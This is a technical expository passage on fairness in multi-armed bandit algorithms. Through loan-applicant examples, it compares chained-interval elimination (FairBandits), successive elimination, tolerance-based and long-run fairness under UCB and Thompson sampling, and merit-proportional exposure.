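Kannan and colleagues state a more general lemma that allows sets other than the chained set. It again assumes that all the intervals contain the true means. For any number k, it is fair to draw lots among the k applicants whose intervals reach highest, together with everyone chained to any of them.

Such a set is closed under chaining, which means that nobody outside it is linked to anybody inside it. It also includes everyone whose interval lies above the interval of someone inside it. Kannan and colleagues print no separate proof, but one follows from these two properties. If i is in the set and j is not, their intervals do not overlap, by the first property, and j's interval does not lie above i's, by the second. So j's interval lies below i's, and j has a strictly lower mean.

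Suppose two more applicants, D and E, have averages of 0.15 and 0.10, and the lender has so far drawn lots among all five. After 5,000 rounds, with 1,000 loans each, the radius is still about 0.10. D and E are linked to each other, but the top of D's interval is about 0.25 and the bottom of C's is about 0.30, so there are two separate chains. The lender may draw lots among A, B and C, or among all five. Other sets are not safe:

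- A and B alone leave out C, who is linked to B and may be just as good.
- A, B, C and D leave out E, who may be as good as D.
- D and E alone leave out three applicants who are certainly better.

In general, the safe sets are the top chain, the top two chains, and so on, up to the whole group. A lender may also treat the chains unequally without excluding anyone, as long as applicants in the same chain have equal probabilities and no applicant has a higher probability than one in a higher chain. For example, A, B and C could each have a probability of 0.3, and D and E 0.05 each. FairBandits chooses only from the top chain because that loses the least reward.

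Using a larger set helps when someone cannot identify the top chain exactly. In one of Kannan and colleagues' settings, the principal sees whom the agent chose but not how the loans turned out. The principal therefore keeps a set that is sure to contain the top chain but may also include weaker applicants. The lemma guarantees that a uniform draw from this set is fair if the set meets the two conditions. However, more loans go to applicants whom a better-informed principal could have excluded.

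*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to a lender who can make several loans in a round, with at most one per applicant. The lender ranks the chains from highest to lowest and gives loans to everyone in each chain in turn. If there aren't enough loans left for a whole chain, the lender chooses uniformly at random among the applicants in it.

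Suppose A, B and C compete with F, whose interval lies entirely above theirs. With two loans, F gets one for certain and the others each have a one-in-three chance of getting the second. A third loan raises their chances to two in three. This is fair because a better applicant can never be in a lower chain than a worse one. If i has a higher mean than j, the top of i's interval cannot be below the bottom of j's, so i is in the same chain as j or a higher one.

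The same paper covers lenders who can make as many loans as they like and may lose money on some of them. Such a lender approves every applicant who might be profitable, which means the top of their interval is above zero, and everyone chained to such an applicant. The lender doesn't need a lottery because it approves everyone in the chain.

### How much worse a chained applicant can be

An applicant in the top chain may be far from the best. The means of two linked applicants can differ by at most the combined width of their intervals, where an interval's width is twice its radius. Each further link can add up to the width of another interval. A chain contains at most k applicants, so Joseph and colleagues conclude that no chained applicant's mean can fall below the best by more than k times the width of the chain's widest interval.

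For A, B and C, the width is about 0.20, so the bound is 0.60. The actual intervals limit the difference to 0.50, from the top of A's interval at 0.80 to the bottom of C's at 0.30. If the averages are exactly right, the lender loses 0.15 per round by drawing lots instead of always choosing A. In the worst case that fits the intervals, with means of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30, the loss is 0.28 per round.

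If a lender kept only applicants directly linked to the best one, everyone in the draw would be within two interval widths of the best. Chaining allows a gap of up to k widths, where k is the number of applicants. Suppose ten applicants have averages of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on to 0.95, each with a radius of 0.05. Each interval just touches the next, so they form a single chain from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.05, reaching this radius takes about 5,200 loans to each applicant. After some 52,000 rounds, an applicant who repays almost nothing could still have the same chance of a loan as one who nearly always repays in full.

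When the widths differ, adding them gives a tighter bound than multiplying the widest by k. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* uses such a sum. In the example where a little-known B links A and C, the widths are 0.04, 0.60 and 0.04. Their sum limits the difference between A and C to 0.68, whereas three times the widest interval is 1.80, which is useless as a bound because means between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

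Both bounds shrink as the lender gathers data. With 100,000 loans to each of three applicants, the confidence radius is about 0.012, so any applicant still in the chain is within about 0.07 of the best. Adding up k interval widths over all the rounds gives the algorithm's regret bound.

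## How arms far from the best are found and removed

In each round of FairBandits, the lender chooses uniformly at random from the applicants in the top chain. Anyone who falls out of the chain is removed permanently, and there is no separate test for weak applicants. How long a weak applicant stays therefore depends on how fast the intervals shrink and on which other applicants remain.

### One round of the algorithm

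The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues starts with every applicant active, each with a placeholder average of 0.5 and an interval from 0 to 1. In every round, the lender cuts the active set down to the top chain, draws one member to receive the loan, and updates only that applicant's average and interval.

Suppose A gets the first loan and repays. With δ = 0.05, the radius after one loan is 1.67, so A's interval now runs from −0.67 to 2.67, wider than before. The extra width does no harm because A is still linked to everyone. Trimming the intervals at 0 and 1 would not add or remove any links, because two overlapping intervals always share a point between their averages.

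The lender picks each new active set from the old one, so the set can shrink but never grow. It may stay the same for thousands of rounds and then lose several applicants at once. If A and B stop overlapping while B and C still overlap, B and C leave together.

As long as every interval contains its applicant's true mean, the best applicant stays in the active set. Suppose A has the highest mean but B's interval currently reaches highest. The top of A's interval is at least A's mean, which is at least B's mean, which is at least the bottom of B's interval. A's interval therefore cannot lie entirely below B's, and it cannot lie entirely above B's because B's reaches highest, so the two overlap and A stays active. The same argument covers ties, so if two applicants were both the best, with means of 0.70, they would share the loans equally forever.

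Everyone the lender has removed has the same probability of being chosen, zero. This is fair among them even if their mean rewards differ, because none is favoured over another. To remove B and C, the lender only has to know that both are worse than everyone who stayed, not which of the two is better.

### Why the intervals keep shrinking

An applicant's interval narrows only when they get loans, so the lender can separate two applicants only if both keep getting them. Joseph and colleagues' lower limit on the number of loans ensures that they do. After t rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ/(2t²), every active applicant has had at least

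t/k − √( (t/2) × ln(2kt²/δ) )

loans. Because the active set never grows, anyone who is active now was active in every earlier round and had a chance of at least 1/k each time. Their expected number of loans is therefore at least t/k. The second term allows for bad luck in the draws, and Hoeffding's inequality gives its size. If we add up the chances of failure over all rounds, the total is about 0.82δ.

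The allowance for bad luck grows roughly with the square root of t, more slowly than the average, so it matters less over time. With three applicants and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed number is 18 percent below the average after 3,000 rounds and 6 percent below it after 30,000. The guarantee is empty early on because the formula gives a negative number for about the first 58 rounds with three applicants and about the first 990 with ten.

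With these counts, no active applicant's radius exceeds 0.111 after 3,000 rounds or 0.036 after 30,000. The radius tends to zero because the number of loans grows in proportion to t, while the formula for the radius contains only the logarithm of t. Any two applicants with different means will therefore separate if the lender makes enough loans.

### Successive elimination

Successive elimination, the standard way to remove weak arms, is older than FairBandits. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) designed it in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* to find the best arm with few trials, not to ensure fairness. The learner tries every remaining arm once, drops any arm whose average trails the highest average by at least two radii, and repeats. In Slivkins's version, the learner drops an arm as soon as its interval lies entirely below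 another arm's. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) contrasts successive elimination with UCB, which uses similar intervals but never removes an arm.

Joseph and colleagues call FairBandits a modification of UCB. Kontalexi (2024), in *Fairness Constraints and Reward Manipulation in Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls it a δ-fair variant of successive elimination. The second description is closer, because FairBandits and successive elimination both treat the remaining arms alike and drop the others permanently.

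Successive elimination violates δ-fairness even before it removes any applicants. It tries the arms in turn, so the history determines which applicant comes next, and that applicant is chosen with probability 1. Shuffling the order before each pass would not solve this, because the last applicant in the pass would still be certain to get the loan. A fair lender has to choose uniformly at random among the remaining applicants every round, and accept that some will be chosen slightly more often than others.

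The larger difference is in the removal rule. To compare the two rules, take the three applicants from the earlier example, with means of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 and δ = 0.05. Assume that their averages equal their means, that they have had equal numbers of loans, and that both rules use the FairBandits radius. Two intervals separate when the gap g between the averages exceeds two radii. Rearranging the formula for the radius gives the number of loans each applicant needs:

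n > 2L/g², where L = ln( (π(t+1))² / (3δ) )

L depends on the number of rounds t, which is 3n while all three applicants are active, so we find n by trial. The gap between A and C is 0.30. After 410 loans to each applicant, or 1,230 rounds, L is 18.42 and 2 × 18.42/0.30² is 409.3. This is less than 410, so successive elimination drops C.

FairBandits keeps C at that point because B still links A and C. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.15. After 5,733 rounds L is 21.49, and the formula requires 1,910.7 loans for each arm. Both links therefore break at 1,911 loans per arm, and FairBandits removes B and C in the same round. Halving the gap by itself multiplies the number of loans needed by four, but L also grows, which raises the factor to about 4.7.

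Successive elimination takes nearly as long to drop B, about 1,850 loans, so the two rules differ mainly in how they treat C. C gets about 1,500 more loans under FairBandits, and each earns the lender 0.30 less than a loan to A.

These figures depend on the choice of radius. Even-Dar and colleagues use wider intervals, which would remove C after about 850 loans. In a real run, the averages also vary by chance. After 1,900 loans, the observed gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.015, so the links may break a few hundred loans earlier or later. If all the intervals contain the true means, the links must break by about 8,700 loans each, because each average is within one radius of its true mean.

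### How the applicants in between delay removal

Under successive elimination, how long an arm survives depends on its distance from the best. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that an arm whose mean is Δ below the best takes on the order of ln(k/(δΔ))/Δ² trials to eliminate. Under FairBandits, an applicant's survival depends on the largest gap between neighbours from the best applicant down to that one. C is removed when any link above it breaks, and the link across the widest gap tends to break first.

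The table shows how many loans each applicant receives before C is removed, for different values of B's mean. A's and C's means stay at 0.70 and 0.40.

| B's mean | Successive elimination | FairBandits |
|---|---|---|
| No B | 389 | 389 |
| 0.65 | 410 | 616 |
| 0.55 | 410 | 1,911 |
| 0.45 | 410 | 616, together with B |

B delays C's removal most when it is halfway between A and C. If B is close to A, the gap below B opens early, and the lender drops C while A and B go on sharing the loans. If B is close to C, the gap above B opens early, and the lender drops both B and C. Telling B and C apart would then take about 21,000 loans to each, but the lender can drop them after 616 because it doesn't need to know which is better.

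The difference can be very large with more applicants. In the earlier example of ten applicants in a single chain from 0 to 1, successive elimination would drop the worst applicant after 40 loans to each, while FairBandits would do so after about 5,200 to each.

Slivkins's analysis of successive elimination relies on the fact that an arm the learner has tried many times cannot be much worse than the best, because otherwise its interval would already have separated from the best arm's. FairBandits lacks this property. C can have had 1,900 loans and still be in the draw, even though the lender has known for the last 1,500 of them that A is better.

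### Knowing that an arm is not the best

After 410 loans each, the radius is just under 0.15. The intervals are about 0.55 to 0.85 for A, 0.40 to 0.70 for B and 0.25 to 0.55 for C. A's interval lies just above C's, so the lender now knows that C is not the best. It doesn't know whether C is worse than B, because their intervals overlap between 0.40 and 0.55.

A lender who only wants to maximize reward can stop lending to C here, since C's rank among the others doesn't matter for finding the best. δ-fairness does not allow this, because B and C may still be equally good.

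If B and C both have means of 0.48, successive elimination will almost always drop one before the other because that applicant's luck was slightly worse. It will therefore be unfair in nearly every run, far more often than δ allows, even though its intervals are valid. So successive elimination is not δ-fair, even if the lender draws lots instead of taking turns.

Even-Dar and colleagues also present median elimination, which drops arms on weaker evidence still. The learner repeatedly removes the half of the arms with the lowest averages. This may remove the best arm, and the method only ensures that, with high probability, an arm nearly as good survives to the end. That is sensible for someone who needs one good arm and can run only a limited number of trials, but when the arms are loan applicants, an applicant could lose every future loan because of a tiny difference in averages.

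With only two applicants, knowing that one is not the best means knowing that the other is better. The two removal rules therefore agree, as the first row of the table shows, and a lender can make successive elimination δ-fair by replacing turn-taking with a coin toss.

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* proves a similar result when an arm's merit varies smoothly with the context. With two arms and enough rounds, an earlier algorithm designed only to keep regret low already satisfies the paper's fairness condition. The proof does not extend to three or more arms, because the learner may have too few observations of an arm in some contexts to rank it, and may drop it there merely because another arm is better. The paper's own algorithm drops an arm only when its estimate is no longer chained to the highest one. Similarly, Kannan and colleagues find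 that when the principal cannot see rewards, perfect fairness is cheap with two arms and expensive with three.

### When the lender drops someone by mistake

If an interval misses the true mean, the lender may drop someone who should have stayed. A dropped applicant gets no more loans, so nothing can correct the mistake. How much harm follows depends on who remains:

- If the lender drops one of two applicants tied for the best, it loses no reward, but every later round is unfair.
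- If it drops A and ends up lending only to B, it loses 0.15 in every later round, and each of those rounds is unfair to A.
- If it drops B while A and C remain, each round is unfair to B until C leaves too. After that only A gets loans, which is the correct result.

A mistake is therefore permanent only if the dropped applicant is at least as good as someone who stays to the end.

The chance of any mistake is at most δ if the intervals are wide enough. But a mistake could add up to 1 to the loss in each round, so the expected loss from mistakes could be as high as δT. With δ fixed at 0.05, this bound grows in proportion to T. Joseph and colleagues therefore require δ to be below 1/√T in their regret bound, which keeps this part of the loss below √T. For 10,000 rounds, δ would have to be below 0.01. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 delays the removal of B and C only slightly in this example,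 from 1,911 loans each to about 2,070.

This protection assumes that the recorded rewards are genuine. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that elimination relies heavily on a short early phase. Someone who falsifies on the order of log T rewards at the start can make the learner permanently drop the best arm. They consider UCB vulnerable too, even though it never removes an arm, because it bases most of its decisions on early observations.

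FairBandits has the same weakness. In the earlier example, two applicants' intervals separated after 24 loans each because one always repaid and the other always defaulted. If both applicants have a true mean of 0.5, about half of their results will already fit this pattern, so an attacker would have to falsify only about 24 of the first 48 results to permanently exclude one of them.

To handle falsified rewards, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination procedure in parallel. The slower copies are used in fewer rounds, so they receive only a small share of the falsified rewards, and when a slower copy drops an arm, the faster ones must drop it too. This limits how much the falsified rewards increase regret, even if the learner doesn't know how much falsification to expect. But each copy still drops an arm once it is shown to be worse than one other, so with three or more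 arms the method would need a chaining rule before it could be δ-fair.

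## Weaker demands: small differences in probability, or equal shares in the long run

FairBandits gives A, B and C the same chance of a loan even when the lender knows that A is better than C, because δ-fairness allows no advantage between two applicants who may be equally good. Researchers have studied two weaker requirements that still treat near-equals alike. One lets choice probabilities differ by up to a fixed tolerance. The other applies to the number of loans each applicant has received by the end, rather than to individual rounds.

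### Tolerating differences up to ε

Kontalexi proposes (ε, δ)-fairness, which adds one term to the strict definition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold in every round t and for every pair of arms i and j:

πᵢ(t) > πⱼ(t) + ε only if μᵢ > μⱼ

With ε = 0 this is δ-fairness, and with ε = 1 it forbids nothing. In the earlier example, A and B both have means of 0.8 and C has a mean of 0.5. Choosing them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 was unfair under the strict rule, but it is fair with ε = 0.1 because A's probability exceeds B's by no more than 0.1. The tolerance applies in every round, which differs from allowing a limited number of unfair rounds.

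Similar ideas appeared earlier. In discussing very large sets of choices, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, by Joseph and colleagues, mentions that approximate fairness would allow an efficient algorithm with similar regret. The 2024 survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* describes a 2017 version for reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations. This version, called "approximate-choice fairness", prevents a learner from choosing equally good actions at very different rates.

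Kontalexi's algorithm uses the same intervals and the same chained active set as FairBandits, but it no longer chooses uniformly among everyone in the chain. In each round, it first sorts the active applicants into groups:

1. The applicant whose interval reaches highest starts the first group, and everyone linked to that applicant joins it.
2. Among those left over, the applicant whose interval reaches highest starts the next group. Everyone left over who is linked to this applicant, or to any member of the group before, joins it.
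3. The second step repeats until everyone has a group.

The algorithm gives every member of a group the same probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities by solving a linear programme that makes the first group's probability as high as possible, provided that no group's probability exceeds the next group's by more than ε and that all the probabilities add up to 1.

In the solution, each group's probability is ε less than that of the group above it, until the probabilities reach zero. With five groups of one applicant each and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Raising the first probability would push the total above 1, because each of the next three would have to rise with it.

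The grouping step would never produce these five groups. Everyone in the active set belongs to one chain, so if there is more than one applicant, at least one other is linked to the top applicant and shares the first group. The same applies to later groups, so only the last can have a single member. For A, B and C, with intervals of 0.60 to 0.80, 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.30 to 0.50, the groups are {A, B} and {C}. With ε = 0.1, A and B each get a probability of 0.367 and C gets 0.267. If the averages are exactly right, the expected loss falls only from 0.150 to 0.135 per round.

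The definition also allows probabilities of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, which would reduce the loss to 0.120. A and C differ by more than 0.1, but this is fair because their intervals prove that A is better. The algorithm does not choose these probabilities because it puts A and B in the same group.

The gain is much larger for longer chains. In the earlier example, ten applicants have averages of 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.95, and their intervals just touch. The algorithm sorts them into five pairs. The table shows each member's probability and the expected loss per round if the averages are right.

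| ε | Top pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Bottom pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Two applicants in the same group have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of two in neighbouring groups differ by at most ε, so a larger difference can arise only between applicants at least two groups apart. Such applicants cannot be linked, since the lower one would then have joined an earlier group. If the intervals contain the true means, the applicant with the higher probability is therefore strictly better, and the choices are fair. The guarantee needs the same small correction to the intervals as FairBandits, with δ/k in place of δ.

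### What the tolerance buys

Kontalexi gives a regret bound of the order of

min(√(1/ε), k) × √(kT ln(kT/δ))

The corresponding bound for FairBandits has k as its first factor. The improvement comes from the shape of the staircase. If m groups have positive probabilities, these sum to at least ε × (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)), and the total cannot exceed 1. So m is at most about √(2/ε), however many applicants there are. An applicant with any chance of a loan is therefore only a few groups below the best, and the loss depends on the number of groups instead of the length of the chain.

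By this bound, a tolerance helps only if ε is above 1/k². For ten applicants the threshold is 0.01, and at that value the loss in the table has barely changed.

However, the proof of the regret bound has a weak step. Kontalexi argues that a better applicant can expect at least as many loans as a worse one. If the better applicant is in a lower group, the upper end of their interval is lower, and the proof replaces both applicants' averages with their true means to conclude that the better applicant must have had more loans. But this ranking occurs in particular histories, often ones where the better applicant has been unlucky, and in those histories the averages do not match the means. The regret bound therefore needs another argument, though the fairness guarantee does not use this step.

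A more basic difficulty is that ε is an absolute difference, while an equal share shrinks as the number of applicants grows. Suppose eleven applicants are equally good and ε = 0.1. A lender could give ten of them a probability of 0.1 each and the eleventh a probability of 0. No difference exceeds ε, so this counts as fair in every round, but after 10,000 rounds ten applicants have about 1,000 loans each and the eleventh has none. With k applicants, the lender can rule out a probability of 0 by choosing ε below 1/(k − 1), which can still be larger than 1/k². But even a small difference adds up if it always favors the same applicant. With a difference of 0.02, one applicant gets about 200 more loans than an equally good one over 10,000 rounds.

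### Equal shares under UCB

One response to this problem is to judge a lender by its totals. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied how standard methods divide their choices between arms of equal or nearly equal merit. One of their motivating examples is a platform that assigns similar tasks to a pool of workers, where fairness means giving similar workers similar amounts of work in almost every run, not just on average over many runs.

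They prove that when UCB chooses between two equally good arms, each arm's share of the choices tends to one half as T grows. With k equally good arms, each arm's share tends to 1/k. If several arms tie for the best and the rest are clearly worse, the tied arms share nearly all the choices equally. The result for more than two arms requires the confidence intervals to be wide enough.

Because UCB always picks the arm with the highest top, and each choice lowers that top, the tops stay nearly level. Equally good arms have similar averages, so level tops mean similar widths, and similar widths mean similar numbers of choices. If the arms differ by Δ, the weaker one needs a wider interval to keep up. For UCB1, the better arm's share λ then settles near the solution of

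1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = Δ × √(T/(2 ln T))

Over 10,000 loans, the better of two applicants gets about 58 percent of the loans if their means differ by 0.01, 65 percent if they differ by 0.02, and 91 percent if they differ by 0.1. The better applicant's share therefore rises gradually with the difference in merit. δ-fairness would allow a fully informed lender to give the better applicant every loan in all three cases.

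Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, extend the formula to any fixed number of arms with any gaps between their means. They call an arm near-optimal if its mean is below the best arm's by much less than √(ln T/T), which is 0.03 for T = 10,000 rounds, and show that UCB chooses all such arms about equally often. For applicants A, B and C with means of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, their formula predicts that UCB would give them about 9,360, 490 and 150 of 10,000 loans. FairBandits would give B and C about 1,900 each before dropping them.

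The equal split takes a very long time to emerge. With 10,000 loans and two applicants who each repay half the time, their average repayment rates typically differ by about 0.01 by chance. UCB1 keeps their upper confidence bounds nearly equal, so it makes about 5,800 loans to the luckier applicant and 4,200 to the other. Kalvit and Zeevi show that the deviation from an equal split shrinks roughly like √(ln ln T/ln T), which falls only from 0.49 to 0.38 as T grows from ten thousand to a billion. They suspect that this slowness led researchers to believe that the shares never settle. Kalvit and Zeevi's earlier paper, *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2020), had already disproved that belief.

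### Lopsided shares under Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can treat identical applicants very differently. Kalvit and Zeevi prove this for a case simple enough to work by hand, in which two applicants always repay. After n₁ loans to the first and n₂ to the second, the chance that the first gets the next loan is

(n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2)

If the first applicant has had nine loans and the second has had one, the first gets the next loan with probability 10/12. Both always repay, so each loan makes the lender more certain about the applicant who got it. The lender remains unsure about the other, who rarely wins the draw. An early lead therefore tends to last. Over a whole run, every possible split is equally likely, from no loans for the first applicant to all of them. In one run in five, one of the two applicants gets less than a tenth of the loans.

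If both applicants always default, n₂ replaces n₁ in the numerator. The applicant with fewer loans is then more likely to get the next one, and the shares tend to one half. The theorem covers only these two extremes. To see what happens in between, Kalvit and Zeevi simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 choices each. UCB1's shares clustered around one half. Under Thompson sampling, the shares quickly spread towards the uniform pattern as the common mean rose above zero.

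Later work shows that this also happens when rewards vary. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports 10,000 runs with two identical arms whose rewards follow a bell curve, and the shares again look uniform between 0 and 1. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, studies a family of methods that includes the version with bell-curve beliefs, and proves that if several arms tie for the best, their shares remain random however long the run. The distribution of those shares depends only on how many arms tie. The number of times an arm is chosen does become predictable if it is the only best arm or is worse than the best.

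Han also shows that the tied arms' shares all follow the same distribution, so before the first round Thompson sampling gives each arm the same expected share. The inequality comes from early luck that later choices do not correct. *Stable Thompson Sampling* proposes drawing samples with more variance than the learner's posterior has, which restores an even split between two equally good arms. Han points out that this also leads to more choices of weaker arms.

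UCB can also stop choosing identical arms equally often if its confidence intervals are narrower. The worst-case regret of UCB1 exceeds the best possible order by a factor of √(ln T), and variants such as MOSS remove this factor by narrowing the intervals of arms the learner has already tried often. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, prove that MOSS and several similar algorithms do not split their choices evenly among identical arms.

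Their proof for two arms supposes that the choices are balanced after a quarter of the rounds. There is a chance, even as T grows, that the second arm has just had a series of low rewards and that the first arm's upper confidence bound stays above the second's in every later round. The first arm then gets all the remaining choices and ends with more than three-quarters of the total. UCB1's margin is large enough to outweigh such a series, but MOSS's margin late in the run is only about as large as the ordinary error in an average. Praharaj and Khamaru leave open whether any method of this type can have both the best worst-case regret and an even split.

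### Why equal totals do not make a round fair

UCB breaks δ-fairness despite its balanced totals, because it picks one arm with probability 1 in each round. With two equally good applicants, every round is unfair by this definition, even if each applicant ends up with half the loans. A lender who alternates between them also breaks δ-fairness. Many people would consider taking turns fair, so they would disagree with this definition about what applicants are owed.

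In any run where the strict rule holds, equally good applicants have the same probability of getting a loan in every round, so their totals differ only by luck. After 10,000 coin tosses between two applicants, each typically has within about 50 loans of 5,000. Under UCB1, each total is typically about 800 loans away from 5,000. Someone who cares only about equal totals among ties would therefore still do better with FairBandits, though UCB gives fewer loans to weaker applicants.

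The appropriate standard depends partly on what each arm represents. If each arm is a worker who stays on a platform for years, missing one job matters little when another soon follows. But if each arm is a class of applicants, equal totals for the class do not help someone who applies only once and has no chance that day.

Equal totals can also hide a pattern in who is shown what. The short-video platform from the earlier example could show two equally good creators equally often, yet always show the same one to viewers of a particular kind. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* makes a similar objection to rules that hold only in expectation or guarantee a minimum number of showings.

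### Equal shares as a reason to work hard

Equal shares may also serve the platform's interest if workers can choose how hard to try. In Esmaeili and colleagues' model, a worker who gets a job first learns how good the result would be without extra effort, then decides whether to improve it or let it get worse. Each job is worth 1 to the worker, minus whatever effort adds to the result. Workers cannot see who gets the other jobs, so they cannot easily collude.

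Esmaeili and colleagues define fairness among the top arms (FATA), which applies to workers who always deliver the highest reward of any worker. Their expected numbers of jobs may differ, but the difference must become negligible compared with the total number of jobs. UCB satisfies FATA, as does a method that usually picks the worker with the highest average reward but occasionally picks at random.

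Suppose two workers produce results worth 0.8 on average without extra effort, and both can raise every result to 1. The effort this takes then reduces a worker's gain by 0.2 a job. If both always deliver results worth 1, UCB1 splits 10,000 jobs about evenly, and each worker gains about 5,000 × 0.8 = 4,000. If one of them averages only 0.9, that worker gets only about 9 percent of the jobs, according to the equation for two unequal arms. Effort then reduces that worker's gain by only 0.1 a job, but the total gain is only about 800.

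The general argument uses two further properties. First, a worker can keep a fixed fraction of the jobs only by matching the standard of the best reliable worker, so slacking saves almost nothing over a long run. Second, a worker who switches to top performance never causes a rival to get more jobs. Together these properties limit what anyone can gain by doing less than their best, and FATA ensures that each top worker also has something to lose. Without FATA, a worker who always delivers top results might still get hardly any jobs, and even a small saving in effort could then be worth more than continued good work. With all three properties, every top worker doing their best is an equilibrium, meaning that over a long run none can gain appreciably by being the only one to change how they work.

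Esmaeili and colleagues also prove that if there are enough top workers, no equilibrium gives the platform much less than top performance. This proof doesn't need FATA, only the other two properties. In the example, three top workers would be enough.

FATA compares expected numbers of jobs, so it is weaker than the balance Kalvit and Zeevi look for. Thompson sampling with two workers who always deliver 1 would satisfy FATA, because each expects half the jobs, even though one may get nearly all of them in a given run. This is enough for the incentive argument, since workers in this model care only about expected gains, but it does little for a worker who ends up with no jobs.

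Permanent elimination creates a different problem. Esmaeili and colleagues point out that under successive elimination, a worker can perform well until the platform has dropped everyone else, then deliver poor work for the rest of the run. FairBandits would divide the jobs evenly among workers who always deliver top results, but it has the same weakness, because once it has dropped all but one worker, it can't replace that worker if they stop trying.

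## The view that weaker arms should keep a share

Once FairBandits has separated A from the other applicants, A gets every loan, and an applicant only slightly worse gets none. Several researchers consider this unfair even if the lender is right about who is best. They would let weaker applicants keep a share of the loans, but they disagree about why, and so about how large the share should be.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

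*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a website that promotes one music album at a time on its front page. An ordinary bandit algorithm soon learns which album attracts the most clicks and keeps showing it, even if others are almost as popular. This can make superstars of a few artists and drive other good ones out of business. The website may also suffer if sellers who get no exposure leave.

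Wang and colleagues therefore want each arm's choice probability, which they call its exposure, to be proportional to its merit. They measure merit by a positive, increasing function f of the mean reward, and the platform chooses this function. With k arms, the fair choice probabilities are

π*ᵢ = f(μᵢ) / (f(μ₁) + f(μ₂) + … + f(μₖ))

Suppose two loan applicants have mean rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. A lender who knows these means and maximizes reward gives the first applicant every loan. If shares are instead proportional to f(μ), where μ is an applicant's mean, then f(μ) = μ gives the first applicant 50.5 percent of the loans. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use f(μ) = exp(cμ), where a larger c favours better arms more strongly. With c = 10, the first applicant gets 52.5 percent, and c would have to be about 460 to raise that to 99 percent. As c grows without limit, the best arm's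 share approaches 100 percent, so maximizing reward is an extreme case of the same rule. The lender has to decide how much a difference in means should count, because the data can only show how large the difference is.

To judge a learner, Wang and colleagues add up how far its choice probabilities are from the fair ones:

fairness regret = sum of |π*ᵢ − πᵢ(t)| over all arms and all rounds

In the example with f(μ) = μ, a lender who always chooses the first applicant has zero ordinary regret but adds 0.99 to fairness regret every round, or about 9,900 over 10,000 loans. A lender who tosses a coin every time adds only 0.01 a round.

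By this measure, FairBandits becomes less fair once it has enough data to tell the two applicants apart. At first it tosses a coin, like the second lender, and stays very close to the fair shares. With δ = 0.05, and averages equal to the true means, it needs about 650,000 loans to each applicant to separate means of 0.51 and 0.50. It then lends only to the stronger applicant, like the first lender, and its total deviation from the fair shares grows by 0.99 a round.

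Wang and colleagues adapt both UCB and Thompson sampling to their rule. In the UCB version, the lender picks, from all the combinations of means that fit its confidence intervals, the one under which proportional shares would earn the most. It then draws an applicant according to those shares. In the Thompson version, the lender draws a possible mean for each applicant from its current beliefs and uses the shares that these means imply. Both methods can favour one of two equally good applicants early on, which δ-fairness forbids. Under fairness regret, such favouritism adds to the total but is acceptable if it fades. For both methods, the total grows only about as fast as √(kT).

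This guarantee requires f to stay above some fixed positive value and to have a limited slope. Otherwise a tiny error in an estimated mean could change the fair shares a great deal. For instance, if f(μ) = μ and the means are 0.002 and 0.001, the fair shares are two-thirds and one-third, although the applicants are almost impossible to tell apart. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition is dropped, there are cases in which every learner's fairness regret is at least 0.015T.

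They also tested how ordinary algorithms divide exposure, using a yeast gene dataset whose 14 classes served as the arms. After two million rounds, UCB and Thompson sampling gave nearly all the exposure to one arm, although another was only slightly worse. The two adapted methods came close to the proportional shares.

### When merit depends on who else is chosen

In *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026) apply proportional exposure to a learner that chooses several arms at once and sees only their combined reward. For example, an advertiser might pay up to K people in a social network to spread a message and see only the total number of people it reached. No arm has a mean reward of its own in this setting, so the advertiser first needs a way to divide the credit among individuals.

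Sharma and colleagues base theirs on the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory. An arm's K-Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the reward when it joins others at random, counting only groups of at most K arms. Suppose K = 2, Ann and Bob each reach the same 60 percent of the network, and Cem reaches the other 40 percent. Ann adds 60 points if she comes first or joins Cem, but nothing if she joins Bob. Her average is 45 points, and so is Bob's. Cem always adds 40. With two places to fill, the proportional rule picks Ann and Bob with probability 0.69 each and Cem with probability 0.62. But only pairs that include Cem reach the whole network, so an advertiser who cared only about reach would always pick him.

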